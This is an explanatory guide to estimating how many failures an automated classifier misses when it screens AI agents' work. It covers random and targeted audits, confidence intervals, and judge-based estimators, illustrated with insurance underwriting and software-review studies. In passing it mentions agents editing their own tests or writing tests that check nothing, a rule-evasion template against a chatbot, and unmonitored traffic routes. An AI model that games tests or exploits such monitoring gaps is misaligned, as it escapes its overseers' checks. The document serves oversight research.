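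### Re-running the cheap check on old cases

An insurer planning an accelerated programme often starts by applying the new rules to applications it has already underwritten in full and comparing the results with the original decisions. If the developer kept its logs and the verdicts from the months when specialists read everything, it can likewise run the classifier on those logs and compare the results with the verdicts. This requires little more than computing time.

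Old cases may not resemble new ones. Applicants in the old pool expected a blood test and probably answered more honestly because of it, according to Morant (2019), in *Thoughts on How an Actuarial Control Cycle can Apply to Accelerated Underwriting*. Insurers have to allow for this, and Morant calls the allowance very hard to derive. Similarly, the developer's old records may come from an earlier model that failed in different ways.

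The classifier will also look too good if the developer trained or tuned it on the same records. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how security teams edit their detection rules, used an automatic detector whose definitions the researchers revised twice after its output looked wrong. They labelled a sample of 120 edits by hand, because better-looking output didn't prove that the detector was accurate. A developer should likewise test the classifier on months of records that weren't used to train or tune it, preferably the most recent.

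### Random holdouts

A random holdout uses current cases. Munich Re's *Random holdouts* recommends that insurers select the holdout after all rules and models have run, and only from applicants whom the fast route would have approved. Some insurers select earlier, so their sample includes people who would have needed more tests anyway.

Klein and Li (2023) surveyed 24 life insurers for the *2022 Accelerated Underwriting Practices Survey Report* and found that the average holdout rate fell from 8% of eligible applications in 2019 to 4% in 2022, mainly because one company cut its rate sharply. Munich Re advises insurers to aim for several hundred to 1,000 cases a year rather than a fixed percentage.

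The insurer pays for the tests it had hoped to avoid, and it also annoys people. The reinsurer SCOR observes that salespeople may have promised a quick decision without mentioning that the applicant could still need a blood test. Munich Re complains that some insurers put up with this and then never use the results to improve their rules. It also warns against treating holdouts as protection. If specialists read one passed record in 200 before the agent's work takes effect, they will stop only about 10 of the 2,000 missed failures.

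For AI agents, a holdout is possible only where the developer can hold back the result. A proposed code change can wait a day for a specialist to review it. But an agent that sends emails or moves money as it works has already acted by the time there is a full record to read, so the developer would have to run it in a test environment or settle for reviewing the record afterwards.

### Post-issue audits

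In a post-issue audit, insurers do the reading after they issue the policy, usually on policies picked at random. Fifteen of Klein and Li's 24 insurers ran such audits, and 12 of those used doctors' records. The customer already has the policy, so nobody withdraws. But the insurer must pay for the records and the time to read them, and Pacific Life Re's *Post issue sampling* notes that underwriters who regularly read 200-page reports miss things.

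The larger problem is that a doctor's file contains different evidence from a medical exam. Pickett and Holt (2019), in *Accelerated Underwriting: Checking the Gauges*, warn insurers not to treat holdouts and audits as interchangeable. The file will almost always lack the nicotine test that insurers run, and SCOR adds that any mention of smoking in it rests on what the patient told the doctor. But later evidence can reveal a condition that the applicant avoided seeing a doctor about until after applying. The audit therefore compares the cheap check with a somewhat different costly check than the holdout does, which is one reason the two designs produce different slippage figures.

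A developer that keeps complete logs is better placed than an insurer, because a specialist who reads a record a week later has the same evidence as one who reads it at once, and the audit delays nobody. The specialist should not know how the job turned out, since a reviewer who has heard about damage will probably judge the record more harshly. The main drawback of auditing later is that harm may already have happened. An insurer that discovers a material lie can sometimes cancel the policy, but a developer often can't reverse what an agent did.

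### Targeted audits

Random samples contain few failures when failures are rare. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) tests AI scanners that search agents' transcripts for violations. It notes that, unless violations are common, random sampling is not an easy way to collect enough of them to measure how many a scanner catches. An alternative is to look where failures are likely. Insurers do this with targeted holdouts and audits, choosing, for example, applicants whom a model flags as possibly hiding a smoking habit, or customers of a sales agent with a poor record.

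Suppose that 20,000 of the developer's passed records show a warning sign, such as an agent editing its own tests, and that these records contain 1,000 of the 2,000 missed failures. Specialists who read 4,900 of them would find about 245 failures, compared with 10 in a random sample that cost the same. The targeted audit is far better for finding failures to fix.

But the developer can't work out from the 245 how many failures the classifier misses. They are 5% of the records read, and applying that rate to all 980,000 records would give 49,000 missed failures, nearly 25 times too many. Applying it only to the 20,000 suspicious records gives the correct figure of 1,000 for that group but leaves the other 960,000 unexamined.

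To get a total, the developer has to sample the other records too, and to know each record's chance of selection. It can then count each failure as one divided by that chance, a method that statisticians call *inverse probability weighting*. If specialists read 4,900 of the 20,000 suspicious records, each had a 24.5% chance, so each failure stands for about 4. If they also read 4,900 of the 960,000 others, each of those had a chance of about 0.5%, so each failure stands for about 196. With 245 failures in the first group and 5 in the second, the estimate is

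245 × 4.08 + 5 × 196 ≈ 1,980

which is close to the true 2,000. The five failures from the unsuspicious records account for half of it, so finding one more or one fewer would move the total by about 200.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* used a version of this method. Half of its sample of 120 came from edits that the detector had rejected, 15 from each of four kinds, and the team scaled the miss rate in each kind by the number of such edits in the full collection. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, examines every flagged report and a random tenth of the rest. A developer could also use the classifier's score to set each record's chance of selection. But a developer can't weight a sample that specialists picked on a hunch, because nobody knows what chance each record had, and no weight can make up for records that had no chance of being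 picked.

### Cases that drop out of the sample

Even a random selection goes wrong if some of the selected cases never get the expensive check. About 10% of applicants withdraw when an insurer picks them for a holdout, according to a 2022 Munich Re survey that Seeman and Herzog cite. Morant suggests that some feel cheated of the quick decision they expected, while others have hidden something and would rather try another insurer.

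Suppose an insurer selects 1,000 applicants for full underwriting, 100 withdraw, and full underwriting would decline 18 of the remaining 900, or 2%. If the people who withdrew were like the rest, the 2% rate applies to all 1,000. If half of them were hiding something serious enough to be declined for, the true rate is 68 in 1,000, or 6.8%. The insurer never covers those 50 people, but it covers similar applicants whom it happened not to select, and their deaths are part of the slippage.

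Pickett and Holt therefore give withdrawals their own row in their results table and compare the count with the number the insurer expected. A comparison is necessary because people abandon applications for many reasons. Klein and Li report an average withdrawal rate of 15% for policies that went through ordinary full underwriting.

Task records can go missing, for example when an agent crashes before it saves its log or a user deletes the data. Sometimes only part of a record survives. Zeng and Hasan's team cut messages to 600 characters before storing them, and in 13% of the flagged items they labelled, the stored text didn't include the words that had triggered the flag. Small losses matter a great deal when failures are rare. If specialists can't open 49 of the 4,900 sampled records (1%), and all 49 are failures, the estimate of missed failures rises from 2,000 to 11,800. That is a worst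 case, but crashes could well be more common on jobs that went wrong. Replacing an unreadable record with the next readable one would hide the problem without solving it.

### Reviewers who can see the cheap verdict

Specialists may be more likely to pass a record if they know that the classifier passed it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Without help, the workers' majority verdicts matched 40% of GPT-4's labels. When other workers could see GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the match rose to between 81% and 87%. GPT-4's score on a common accuracy measure, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers graded it against the labels from workers who had seen its suggestions.

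The task was subjective and the workers weren't experts, so specialists with clear criteria may be harder to sway. But if the classifier's verdict sways reviewers at all, they will record some of the failures it missed as correct passes, and its miss rate will look lower than it is. It takes little effort to guard against this by having reviewers judge each case before they see the verdict, as annotators did in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project to label text in several languages.

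Hiding the verdict from the specialists may not be enough, because they can guess it from the queue. In a batch of only passed records, about one in 500 would be a failure, and people who expect to find nothing tend to skim. If the developer mixes the 4,900 sampled records with the 20,000 flagged ones, about one in 12 is a failure and the specialists can't tell which group a record came from. The developer can also plant some known failures to check whether the specialists are paying attention. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) included eight known fallacies among the arguments given to three annotators, who caught seven, seven and six of them.

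### Repeated records and routes that nobody samples

Ten failures from ten users are much better evidence than ten from one user who ran the same faulty job all month. In the second case, a random sample of records still gives the right answer on average, but the result depends heavily on whether the sample includes that user's records. A formula that treats the ten failures as independent will give too narrow a range. In the data that Zeng and colleagues studied, 37% of flagged messages were exact copies of earlier flagged ones, and a single template for getting round a chatbot's rules accounted for 191 flags. The developer should log the user, job template and model version for each record so that it can treat related records as a group.

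An audit also can't reveal anything about work outside the pool it samples from. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that less than 0.1% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic went unmonitored, mainly in custom or local setups. For the invented developer, 0.1% would be 1,000 records a month. If an unusual setup made half of them fail, they would add 500 failures to the 2,000 that the classifier misses.

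The stated audit rate can hide such gaps. One insurer in Klein and Li's survey had a 10% holdout target but applied it only to applicants who had completed every step of the process, about 44% of those eligible, so the target amounted to 4.4% of all eligible applicants.

### A sampling protocol

A developer could put these precautions together as follows.

1. List every route by which an agent's work can take effect, including any that bypass the classifier, and count the records on each.
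2. Wait for the classifier's final verdict, then use a random-number generator to select from the passed records. Some insurers take every tenth case, but a pattern like that is easier to predict and could coincide with some regular feature of the work.
3. Give every passed record some chance of selection, with a higher chance for jobs that could do more damage. Log the chance for each record at the time, whether or not the draw selects it, along with the user, the job template and the versions of the model and classifier.
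4. Remove the classifier's verdict, mix the selected records with flagged ones and add a few known failures.
5. Have a specialist decide "pass", "fail" or "can't tell" and write down the reason before seeing the classifier's verdict. Where the two disagree, record what evidence made the difference.
6. Keep every selected record in the results, with separate rows for missing records and for "can't tell", and calculate the miss rate with those counted first as passes and then as failures.
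7. Keep targeted audits in a separate file unless their selection chances are known.
8. Start with a high audit rate and lower it as results accumulate. Seeman and Herzog say that some insurers check every case during a pilot.

The developer might start by reading 5% of passed records, which is 49,000 a month at a cost of $245,000. If the classifier misses 2,000 failures a month, this would find about 100 of them. The developer could later drop to one record in 200, which would cut the monthly cost to $24,500 and the expected number of failures found to 10. A new model or classifier would be a reason to raise the rate again. The developer should also compare the number of records it planned to read with the number it did read, because audits are easy to neglect. In 2020, 8 of the 20 insurers that answered Klein and Li's question had held out fewer applicants than they intended.

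## Estimating the rate of missed failures from a random audit

Suppose the developer draws 6,000 of a month's 980,000 passed records at random and pays its specialists $30,000 to read them. They find 6 failures, so the estimated residual failure rate is 0.1%, or about 980 missed failures among that month's passed records. The specialists also confirmed 2,000 failures among the flagged records, so the estimated miss rate is 980 out of 2,980, or 33%.

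Earlier examples assumed that the classifier missed 2,000 failures. A real developer never knows the true number, and a different draw of 6,000 records would have given a different estimate. Each failure in the sample represents about 163 in the full pile, so finding seven failures instead of six would have raised the estimate from 980 to 1,143. The developer therefore needs a range as well as an estimate.

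### The exact binomial interval

One good way to get a range is to try possible true rates and discard those under which a count of six would be very surprising.

If the true rate were 0.25%, or 2,450 missed failures a month, an audit of 6,000 records would turn up 15 failures on average, and six or fewer less than 1% of the time, so we can rule that rate out. If the classifier missed 2,000 a month, the audit would turn up about 12 on average, and six or fewer about 4% of the time, which is not rare enough to rule out. A true rate of 0.03%, or 294 missed failures a month, would produce six or more only about 1% of the time, so we can rule that out.

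The *exact binomial interval*, which statisticians also call the Clopper–Pearson interval, draws the line at 2.5% on each side. For a sample of *n* records and a true failure rate *p*,

chance of exactly *k* failures = [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Adding up these chances gives the two limits:

- The upper limit is the *p* at which the chance of six or fewer failures is 2.5%.
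- The lower limit is the *p* at which the chance of six or more failures is 2.5%.

For *x* failures in *n* records, a spreadsheet calculates the lower limit as BETA.INV(0.025, *x*, *n* − *x* + 1) and the upper limit as BETA.INV(0.975, *x* + 1, *n* − *x*).

For 6 failures in 6,000 records, the limits are 0.037% and 0.218%, or roughly 360 to 2,130 missed failures a month. To get a range for the miss rate, we put each limit into the formula:

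lowest: 360 / (360 + 2,000) = 15%

highest: 2,130 / (2,130 + 2,000) = 52%

So the classifier might miss as few as one failure in seven or as many as one in two. This range treats the count of 2,000 caught failures as exact, which is reasonable because the specialists read every flagged record. A developer that only sampled the flagged records would also have to account for sampling error in that count.

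The range depends mostly on how many failures the specialists find. Other counts from the same audit would have given the following.

| Failures found in 6,000 | Estimated missed failures a month | 95% range | 95% range for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 163 | 4 to 910 | 0.2% to 31% |
| 3 | 490 | 100 to 1,430 | 5% to 42% |
| 6 | 980 | 360 to 2,130 | 15% to 52% |
| 12 | 1,960 | 1,010 to 3,420 | 34% to 63% |

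These ranges overlap a great deal, so a developer that finds 3 failures with one classifier and 6 with another has very little reason to think the first is better.

Reading four times as many records roughly halves the width of the range. If the developer read 24,000 records for $120,000 and found 24 failures, the estimate would still be 980 and the range would narrow to about 630 to 1,460. Combining four monthly audits of 6,000 records would work equally well, provided that neither the agents nor the classifier had changed between audits.

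The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for related failures (such as several from one user's faulty job) or mistakes by the specialists.

Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 6 in 6,000, it gives 196 to 1,764 missed failures, which is too low at both ends. The formula assumes that chance errors are symmetrical, but a count this small can land further above its expected value than below it. The range becomes less accurate as the count shrinks. When the count is zero, the range is zero to zero, which would mean the developer could be certain that the classifier never misses a failure.

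The original version of METR's *Research Update* (2025) contained this mistake. Staff reviewed 15 AI-written code changes and found none ready to merge, and the chart showed a 95% range of zero to zero for the success rate. Fifteen failures out of 15 are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 18%. METR later noted the error and replaced the chart.

### When the audit finds no failures

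If the specialists had read 6,000 passed records and found no failures, the developer could still estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that 6,000 random records contain no failures is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁰⁰. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of 0.05%.

There is a handy shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for any reasonably large sample the answer is close to

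highest plausible rate = 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Here it gives an upper bound of 3/6,000, or 0.05%, which is up to 490 missed failures a month. Since the classifier catches 2,000, its miss rate could be as high as 20% even though the audit found no missed failures.

The rule of three puts the whole 5% chance of error on the upper side, because a count of zero leaves no lower limit to estimate. Allowing only 2.5% on that side, as in the interval above, would replace the 3 with 3.7 and give about 600 missed failures. Either convention is fine if the developer says which one it used. Below, upper limits for zero counts use the rule of three or its exact equivalent, and two-sided ranges use 2.5% on each side.

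### How many records to read

Inverting the rule gives the audit size needed to show that the residual failure rate is below a target. If the audit finds failures, the required size increases. The figures below are rounded and use the same one-sided 95% standard.

| Target rate | Missed failures a month at that rate | Records to read if 0 fail | If 1 fails | If 5 fail | Cost if 0 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
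| 1% | 9,800 | 300 | 475 | 1,050 | $1,500 |
| 0.1% | 980 | 3,000 | 4,750 | 10,500 | $15,000 |
| 0.01% | 98 | 30,000 | 47,500 | 105,000 | $150,000 |

Each tenfold cut in the target rate of missed failures makes the required audit ten times larger. The total number of passed records hardly matters, as long as auditors read only a small fraction of them. A developer with 10 million passed records would also need to audit 3,000 and find no failures to show a rate below 0.1%, although a 0.1% rate would mean 10,000 missed failures.

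The "0 fail" column gives the cheapest audit, but a developer that plans on finding no failures will usually find at least one. Suppose the true rate is 0.05%, half the 0.1% target. An audit of 3,000 records would contain 1.5 failures on average, and none at all only 22% of the time. The other 78% of the time, the developer would fail to show that its classifier meets the target, even though it does. For about a four-in-five chance of success, the developer would have to read about 19,500 records, at a cost of $97,500, and could then tolerate up to 12 failures.

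The developer should also fix the size of the audit before it starts. Each extension after a failure gives a bad classifier another chance to pass, so the true chance of wrongly clearing it rises above 5%. For example, if the specialists find one failure in the first 3,000 records, the developer might ask them to read another 1,750, and then extend the audit again if they find another failure.

A target for the miss rate can be much harder to meet than a target for the residual failure rate. To show that the classifier misses less than 10% of failures, the developer would have to show that it misses fewer than about 222 a month, because 222 is 10% of 2,222. That is a residual failure rate of 0.023%, so the developer would have to read about 13,200 records, at a cost of $66,000, and find no failures. For a miss rate below 1%, the limit is about 20 missed failures among 980,000 records. The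 developer would then have to read roughly 145,000 records, for more than $700,000, and again find no failures.

### Validating an AI judge on 50 or 100 cases

Researchers who validate an AI judge often compare it with humans on far fewer cases than this. Suppose a developer's specialists read 100 randomly chosen records that a judge had passed and found no failures. The developer might report that the judge had "no false negatives" (missed failures). By the rule of three, the residual failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. For the invented developer, that would be nearly 29,000 missed failures a month against 2,000 caught, a miss rate of 94%. With 50 records, the upper limits would be 57,000 missed failures a month and a miss rate of 97%.

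A validation set with more failures gives a more precise estimate of the miss rate, because the precision depends on how many failures the judge could have missed. In the study of clinical language models described earlier, the AI judge flagged all eight responses that clinicians considered unsafe, but with only eight failures, the true miss rate could still be as high as 31%. The judge passed about 67 of the 120 responses, none of them unsafe, so the residual failure rate could be as high as 4.4%.

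*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) gives enough detail to work out both rates. It tests AI agents that combine facts from several web pages into one answer, and uses GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether each answer is fully correct. Human annotators checked 50 of these verdicts and agreed with 48 (96%).

The annotators marked 43 of the 50 answers as wrong, and the judge had passed one of those. The miss rate is therefore 1 in 43, or 2.3%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.1% to 12%. But the judge passed only seven answers in all, so the residual failure rate, the share of passed answers that are wrong, is 1 in 7, or 14%, with an interval of 0.4% to 58%. That interval is so wide that the sample shows almost nothing about how far to trust an answer the judge accepts. The researchers also chose the 50 answers to cover different kinds, so the 14% may not apply to the judge's verdicts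 as a whole. They use the judge to compare models on average, where a few errors matter less than they would in screening individual answers.

Auditing more cases would not help if the published figures left out whether the errors were wrong passes or wrong rejections. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on long data-analysis jobs, reports that a blind human audit of its AI judge found 93.11% agreement and a kappa of 0.8623. These figures imply that about half the answers were wrong, and that the judge and the humans disagreed on 6.9% of all answers. The judge's miss rate would be about 14% if it had wrongly passed all the disputed answers, and zero if it had wrongly rejected them all. Publishing the counts of right and wrong answers that the judge passed and rejected would settle the question, as *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* does.

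Another approach is to build a test set entirely from known failures. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, tested a language-model tool that looks for security flaws. They gave it 50 pieces of code, each with one flaw that its developers had since discovered and fixed. The tool missed 11 of the 50 flaws, a miss rate of 22% with a range of 12% to 36%. That range is fairly wide, but 50 random pieces of code would have been far less informative, because most would have had no known flaw to miss.

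An AI judge decided whether each of the tool's reports described the known flaw. Liu and Böhme then rechecked by hand every report the judge had accepted, so that the judge's mistakes could not make the tool look better than it was. This was feasible because the tool produced only 310 reports, whereas the invented developer would have to reread 980,000 records.

The developer can't easily build a set of known failures either, since the classifier caught nearly all the failures it knows of. Planted failures would measure the miss rate only for the kinds of failure somebody thought to plant. To show a miss rate below 5%, the developer would need at least 59 representative failures, all of which the classifier flagged. At the estimated 2,980 failures per million records, specialists would have to read about 20,000 unscreened records to find that many, which would cost roughly $100,000.

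### When maintainers review code that passed its tests

Software testing provides one of the clearest comparisons of a cheap check (a suite of automated tests) with an expensive one (review by a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes go into a project).

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the study mentioned earlier, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing patches. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change.) The study uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, where a patch counts as a fix if it passes automated tests. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects, which account for 95 of the 500 problems. Five models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, had each attempted all 95, for a total of 475 attempts.

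Of these patches, 265 passed the tests, and the maintainers reviewed all 265 without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests and 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before.

The pass rate was on average 34.9 percentage points higher under the tests than under the maintainers' review. Over 475 attempts, that is about 165 patches that passed the tests but failed the review. LeadDev, a trade publication, reports a rejection rate of between half and two-thirds, depending on the model, which is consistent with these figures.

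| | Count | Share | Exact 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-passing AI patches that maintainers rejected | about 165 of 265 | 62% | 56% to 68% |
| Accepted human patches that maintainers rejected | 15 of 47 | 32% | 19% to 47% |
| Problems on which maintainers would have accepted a patch that failed the tests | 1 of 27 | 3.7% | 0.1% to 19% |

The 62% is the tests' residual failure rate. We can also estimate their miss rate. The tests failed 210 of the 475 patches, and METR assumes that maintainers would have rejected all 210. The last row of the table broadly supports this. On that assumption, about 375 patches were bad, and the tests passed 165 of them, or 44%.

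The range of 56% to 68% is probably too narrow because the 265 patches are not independent. They cover 95 problems, each of which appears up to five times, and weak tests for one problem could let through a bad patch from every model.

METR's "roughly half" is lower than 62% because METR adjusted for how often the maintainers accepted human patches. They accepted about 100 of the 265 AI patches, or 38%. Dividing that by the 68% of human patches they accepted gives 55%, so the adjusted rejection rate is about 45%. METR acknowledges that its confidence intervals omit the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from only 47 patches. If the true acceptance rate for human patches were 53% or 81%, the two ends of its range, the adjusted rejection rate would be 29% or 53%, respectively. Reviewing a few dozen more human patches would have reduced the uncertainty in the adjusted rate more than reviewing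 another hundred AI patches.

Some features of the design probably made the maintainers more lenient. METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests, because the maintainers couldn't run the usual checks on old versions of the code, and asked them to ignore whether a patch included its own tests. But each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

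A few hundred cases were enough here because failures were common. If the residual failure rate were 0.1%, an audit of 265 records would find no failures about three-quarters of the time.

The earlier *Research Update* shows how much the result can also depend on what counts as a failure. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and ran the agent's code against tests written by the people who originally did the work. METR staff, not the projects' maintainers, then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks. Four of the 15 attempts had passed the tests, but none of these was ready to merge.

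If a failure is any patch that isn't ready to merge, the residual failure rate is 4 out of 4, and even this small sample shows that the true rate is at least 40%. But one of METR's worked examples, a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji in half, behaved exactly like the human version. It lacked adequate tests and documentation, which METR estimated someone could fix in 15 minutes. If a failure is a patch that gets the core function wrong, the rate is 1 in 4, with a range of 0.6% to 81%, which is too wide to be useful.

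Coding agents can also write their own tests, which may not test much. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' changes meant to speed up software. In 17 of 28 accepted changes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them was no evidence that the change had worked. Human approval was not conclusive either, since 9 of 30 accepted changes brought no significant gain or made the software slower.

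The invented developer faces the same decision about its 6 failures. If four are incomplete logs and two are deleted customer files, the estimate of 980 missed failures a month is correct, but the developer probably cares most about the two deletions in 6,000 records. Those scale up to about 330 deletions a month, with a range of 40 to 1,180. An audit large enough to estimate all failures together can be much too small to estimate the serious ones, so the developer should decide which kinds to count separately before it chooses how many records to read.

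## Using the cheap check's scores to need fewer human reviews

The random audit of 6,000 passed records gave the developer a wide range for missed failures, from 360 to 2,130 a month. The audit did not use the classifier's scores, which show how suspicious each of the 980,000 passed records looks. The developer can use these scores at no extra cost, either to calculate the estimate after an audit or to choose which records to review before it.

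### Correcting the flagged share for known error rates

Some developers let an AI judge work alone and report the share of cases it flags as the failure rate. Rogan and Gladen, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave a correction. It needs two figures: the sensitivity (one minus the miss rate) and the *specificity*, which is the share of acceptable cases that the cheap check passes. Flags come from both real failures and false alarms, so

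flagged share = failure rate × sensitivity + (1 − failure rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the failure rate gives

failure rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes this correction for AI judges, using a set of human-labelled cases to estimate the two error rates. A developer could in principle reuse one labelled set for several models, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, but only if the judge has the same error rates on all of them.

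The correction is very fragile when failures are rare. Suppose nobody reads the flagged records in the running example, and the classifier's sensitivity, estimated from labelled cases, is 67%. The classifier flags 2% of all records.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected failure rate | Failures a month |
|---|---|---|
| 98.4% | 0.6% | 6,100 |
| 98.2% | 0.3% | 3,100 |
| 98.0% | 0% | 0 |
| 97.8% | −0.3% | −3,100 |

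The formula subtracts the expected false alarms from the flags, and here the two numbers are almost equal. At a specificity of 98.2%, about 18,000 of the 20,000 flags are false alarms. At 98.0%, all 20,000 are. The developer would need a very large labelled set to tell these cases apart. With 1,000 acceptable records, the estimate of specificity has a 95% range of about 0.8 points either way, which is wider than the range of specificities in the table.

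Published studies have run into this problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from scientific reviews were similar. The model wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, or 3.2%, so the researchers set the corrected share to zero whenever the model matched fewer than 3.2% of pairs. With only three errors, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 9%, and the study includes this uncertainty in its ranges. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on one dataset from only three labelled cases, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

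The formula also fails when a check never flags anything, because the corrected rate is then zero or negative whatever the error rates are. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human review confirmed 23 defects. However, in 125 of a set of 220 conversations, the AI judge had written a note about a suspected bug, but the software that made the pass-or-fail decision ignored the notes. A developer could use such notes as a score.

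The correction doesn't help the hypothetical developer, because its specialists read every flagged record and count the false alarms directly. The only unknown is the number of missed failures, and the developer would already need that number to calculate the sensitivity that the correction uses.

### Whether an AI judge saves human labels

Human labels spent on measuring a judge's error rates could instead go to auditing cases directly. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, worked out which use gives a more precise failure rate. Let θ be the failure rate, *s* the judge's sensitivity and α its false-alarm rate (one minus specificity). If judge verdicts are free and unlimited, then for equal precision

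(labels for direct audit) / (labels for judge route) = θ(1 − θ)(*s* − α)² / [θ√(*s*(1 − *s*)) + (1 − θ)√(α(1 − α))]²

The judge saves labels only if this ratio exceeds 1. The researchers calculated it for eight models that judged one another's answers to multiple-choice questions with known answers. The judge saved labels in 6 of the 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, and in none on MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images.

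Accurate judges often failed this test. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about GPT-5.5's answers 84% of the time, but the ratio was 0.25, so using the judge would require four times as many human labels as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right nearly as often. The best pairing, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, had a ratio of 1.45.

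Choi and colleagues then added the price of running the judge. In the six successful pairings, using the judge saved money when a human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. At $5 a label, five of the six would save money. Actual savings would be smaller, because the calculation assumes the developer can choose how many correct and incorrect answers to label before anyone has read them.

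The ratio is about 0.07 for the invented classifier, with a failure rate of 0.3%, a sensitivity of 67% and a false-alarm rate of 1.8%. Estimating the failure rate this way would take about 14 times as many human labels as auditing records at random.

### The difference estimator

A safer method uses the scores on all the cases and corrects them with the audited ones. Count a human verdict as 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Then

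estimated failure rate = average score over all cases + average of (human verdict − score) over the audited cases

Survey statisticians call this the *difference estimator*. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (PPI, 2023) brought the idea to machine learning, and *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) shows that the two formulas are identical for estimating an average.

Suppose the classifier's scores average 0.30% over all 980,000 passed records. In the random sample of 6,000, the scores average 0.28%, but only 0.10% of the records fail. The scores therefore overstate the sample's failure rate by 0.18 percentage points. Subtracting this from 0.30% gives an estimated failure rate of 0.12% for all passed records, or about 1,180 missed failures. The estimate is higher than the sample's 0.10% because the sampled records had slightly lower scores on average than the full set.

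The scores in this example are about three times too high, but adding the gap removes the bias. If the classifier gave every record a score of 90%, the estimate would still be 90% + (0.10% − 90%) = 0.10%, the same as the audit alone. A random sample has, on average over repeated draws, the same mean score as the pile it came from, so the scores don't bias the estimate, however bad the classifier is.

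A bad judge can still make the estimate less precise. For *n* audited cases out of a much larger number,

variance of the estimate = variance of (human verdict − score) / *n*

The variance would be zero if the scores matched the human verdicts exactly, but scores that are noise add their own variance to that of the verdicts. For the developer, scores with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and no relation to failures would raise the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) from about 400 missed failures to 750. *Prediction-Powered Inference* reports a smaller effect of the same kind, in which a poor model of deforestation raised the number of labelled points needed for a statistical test from 35 to 40.

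A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the scores by a weight, which is set near zero if the scores are uninformative. In large samples this never does worse than human labels alone. But the weight has to be estimated from the labelled cases, and *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that with few labels, the error in that estimate can cancel out the benefit of using the scores. For normally distributed data, the scores help only if their correlation with human verdicts exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of labels. With 100 labels, that is about 0.10. Calculating the weight and the range from the same labels also tends to make the range too narrow. The usual remedy is to split the labels in half, use each half to set the weight for the other, and average the two results.

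### How many reviews a good score replaces

Kim turns this into a way to plan a study. The cheap judge rates all *N* cases, and humans review a random *n* of them. Let *n*\* be the number of human reviews that would give the desired precision without a judge, and ρ the correlation between the human ratings and the ratings predicted from the judge. Rearranging Kim's variance equation gives

*n* = *N*(1 − ρ²) / (*N*/*n*\* − ρ²)

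In Kim's example, ρ² is 0.7 and a study would need 200 human reviews without the judge. If the judge rates 2,000 cases, 65 human reviews are enough. Rating more cases helps less and less, because the number of human reviews, *n*, can't fall below *n*\*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here. If ρ² is only 0.1 and the study would need 100 reviews without the judge, increasing the judge's cases from 200 to 400 cuts the human reviews from 95 to 92.

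The value of ρ² has to come from a pilot study. If the pilot overstates it, the main study will have too few human reviews, so Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low figure.

When failures are rare, ρ² is usually tiny. For a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts, it is roughly the share of failures that the judge flags multiplied by the share of its flags that are correct. Suppose the top-scored tenth of the developer's passed records holds 80% of the missed failures. Only 0.8% of the records in that tenth would be failures, so ρ² would be about 0.005. Kim's formula would give 5,970 reviews instead of 6,000, which saves $150.

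A finer score from the same classifier wouldn't help much. The specialists confirm 10% of the flagged records as failures. Passed records have lower scores, so if a higher score means a higher chance of failure, even the most suspicious passed record has less than a 10% chance. That puts ρ² among passed records below 0.1, so the finer score would save less than about a tenth of the reviews. To save more, the developer would need a different judge that catches failures the classifier misses. If that judge flagged half of those failures and half its flags were correct, ρ² would be about 0.25 and the developer could drop 1,500 reviews, saving $7,500. But running the judge on 980,000 records at one cent each would cost $9,800.

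### Auditing suspicious records more heavily

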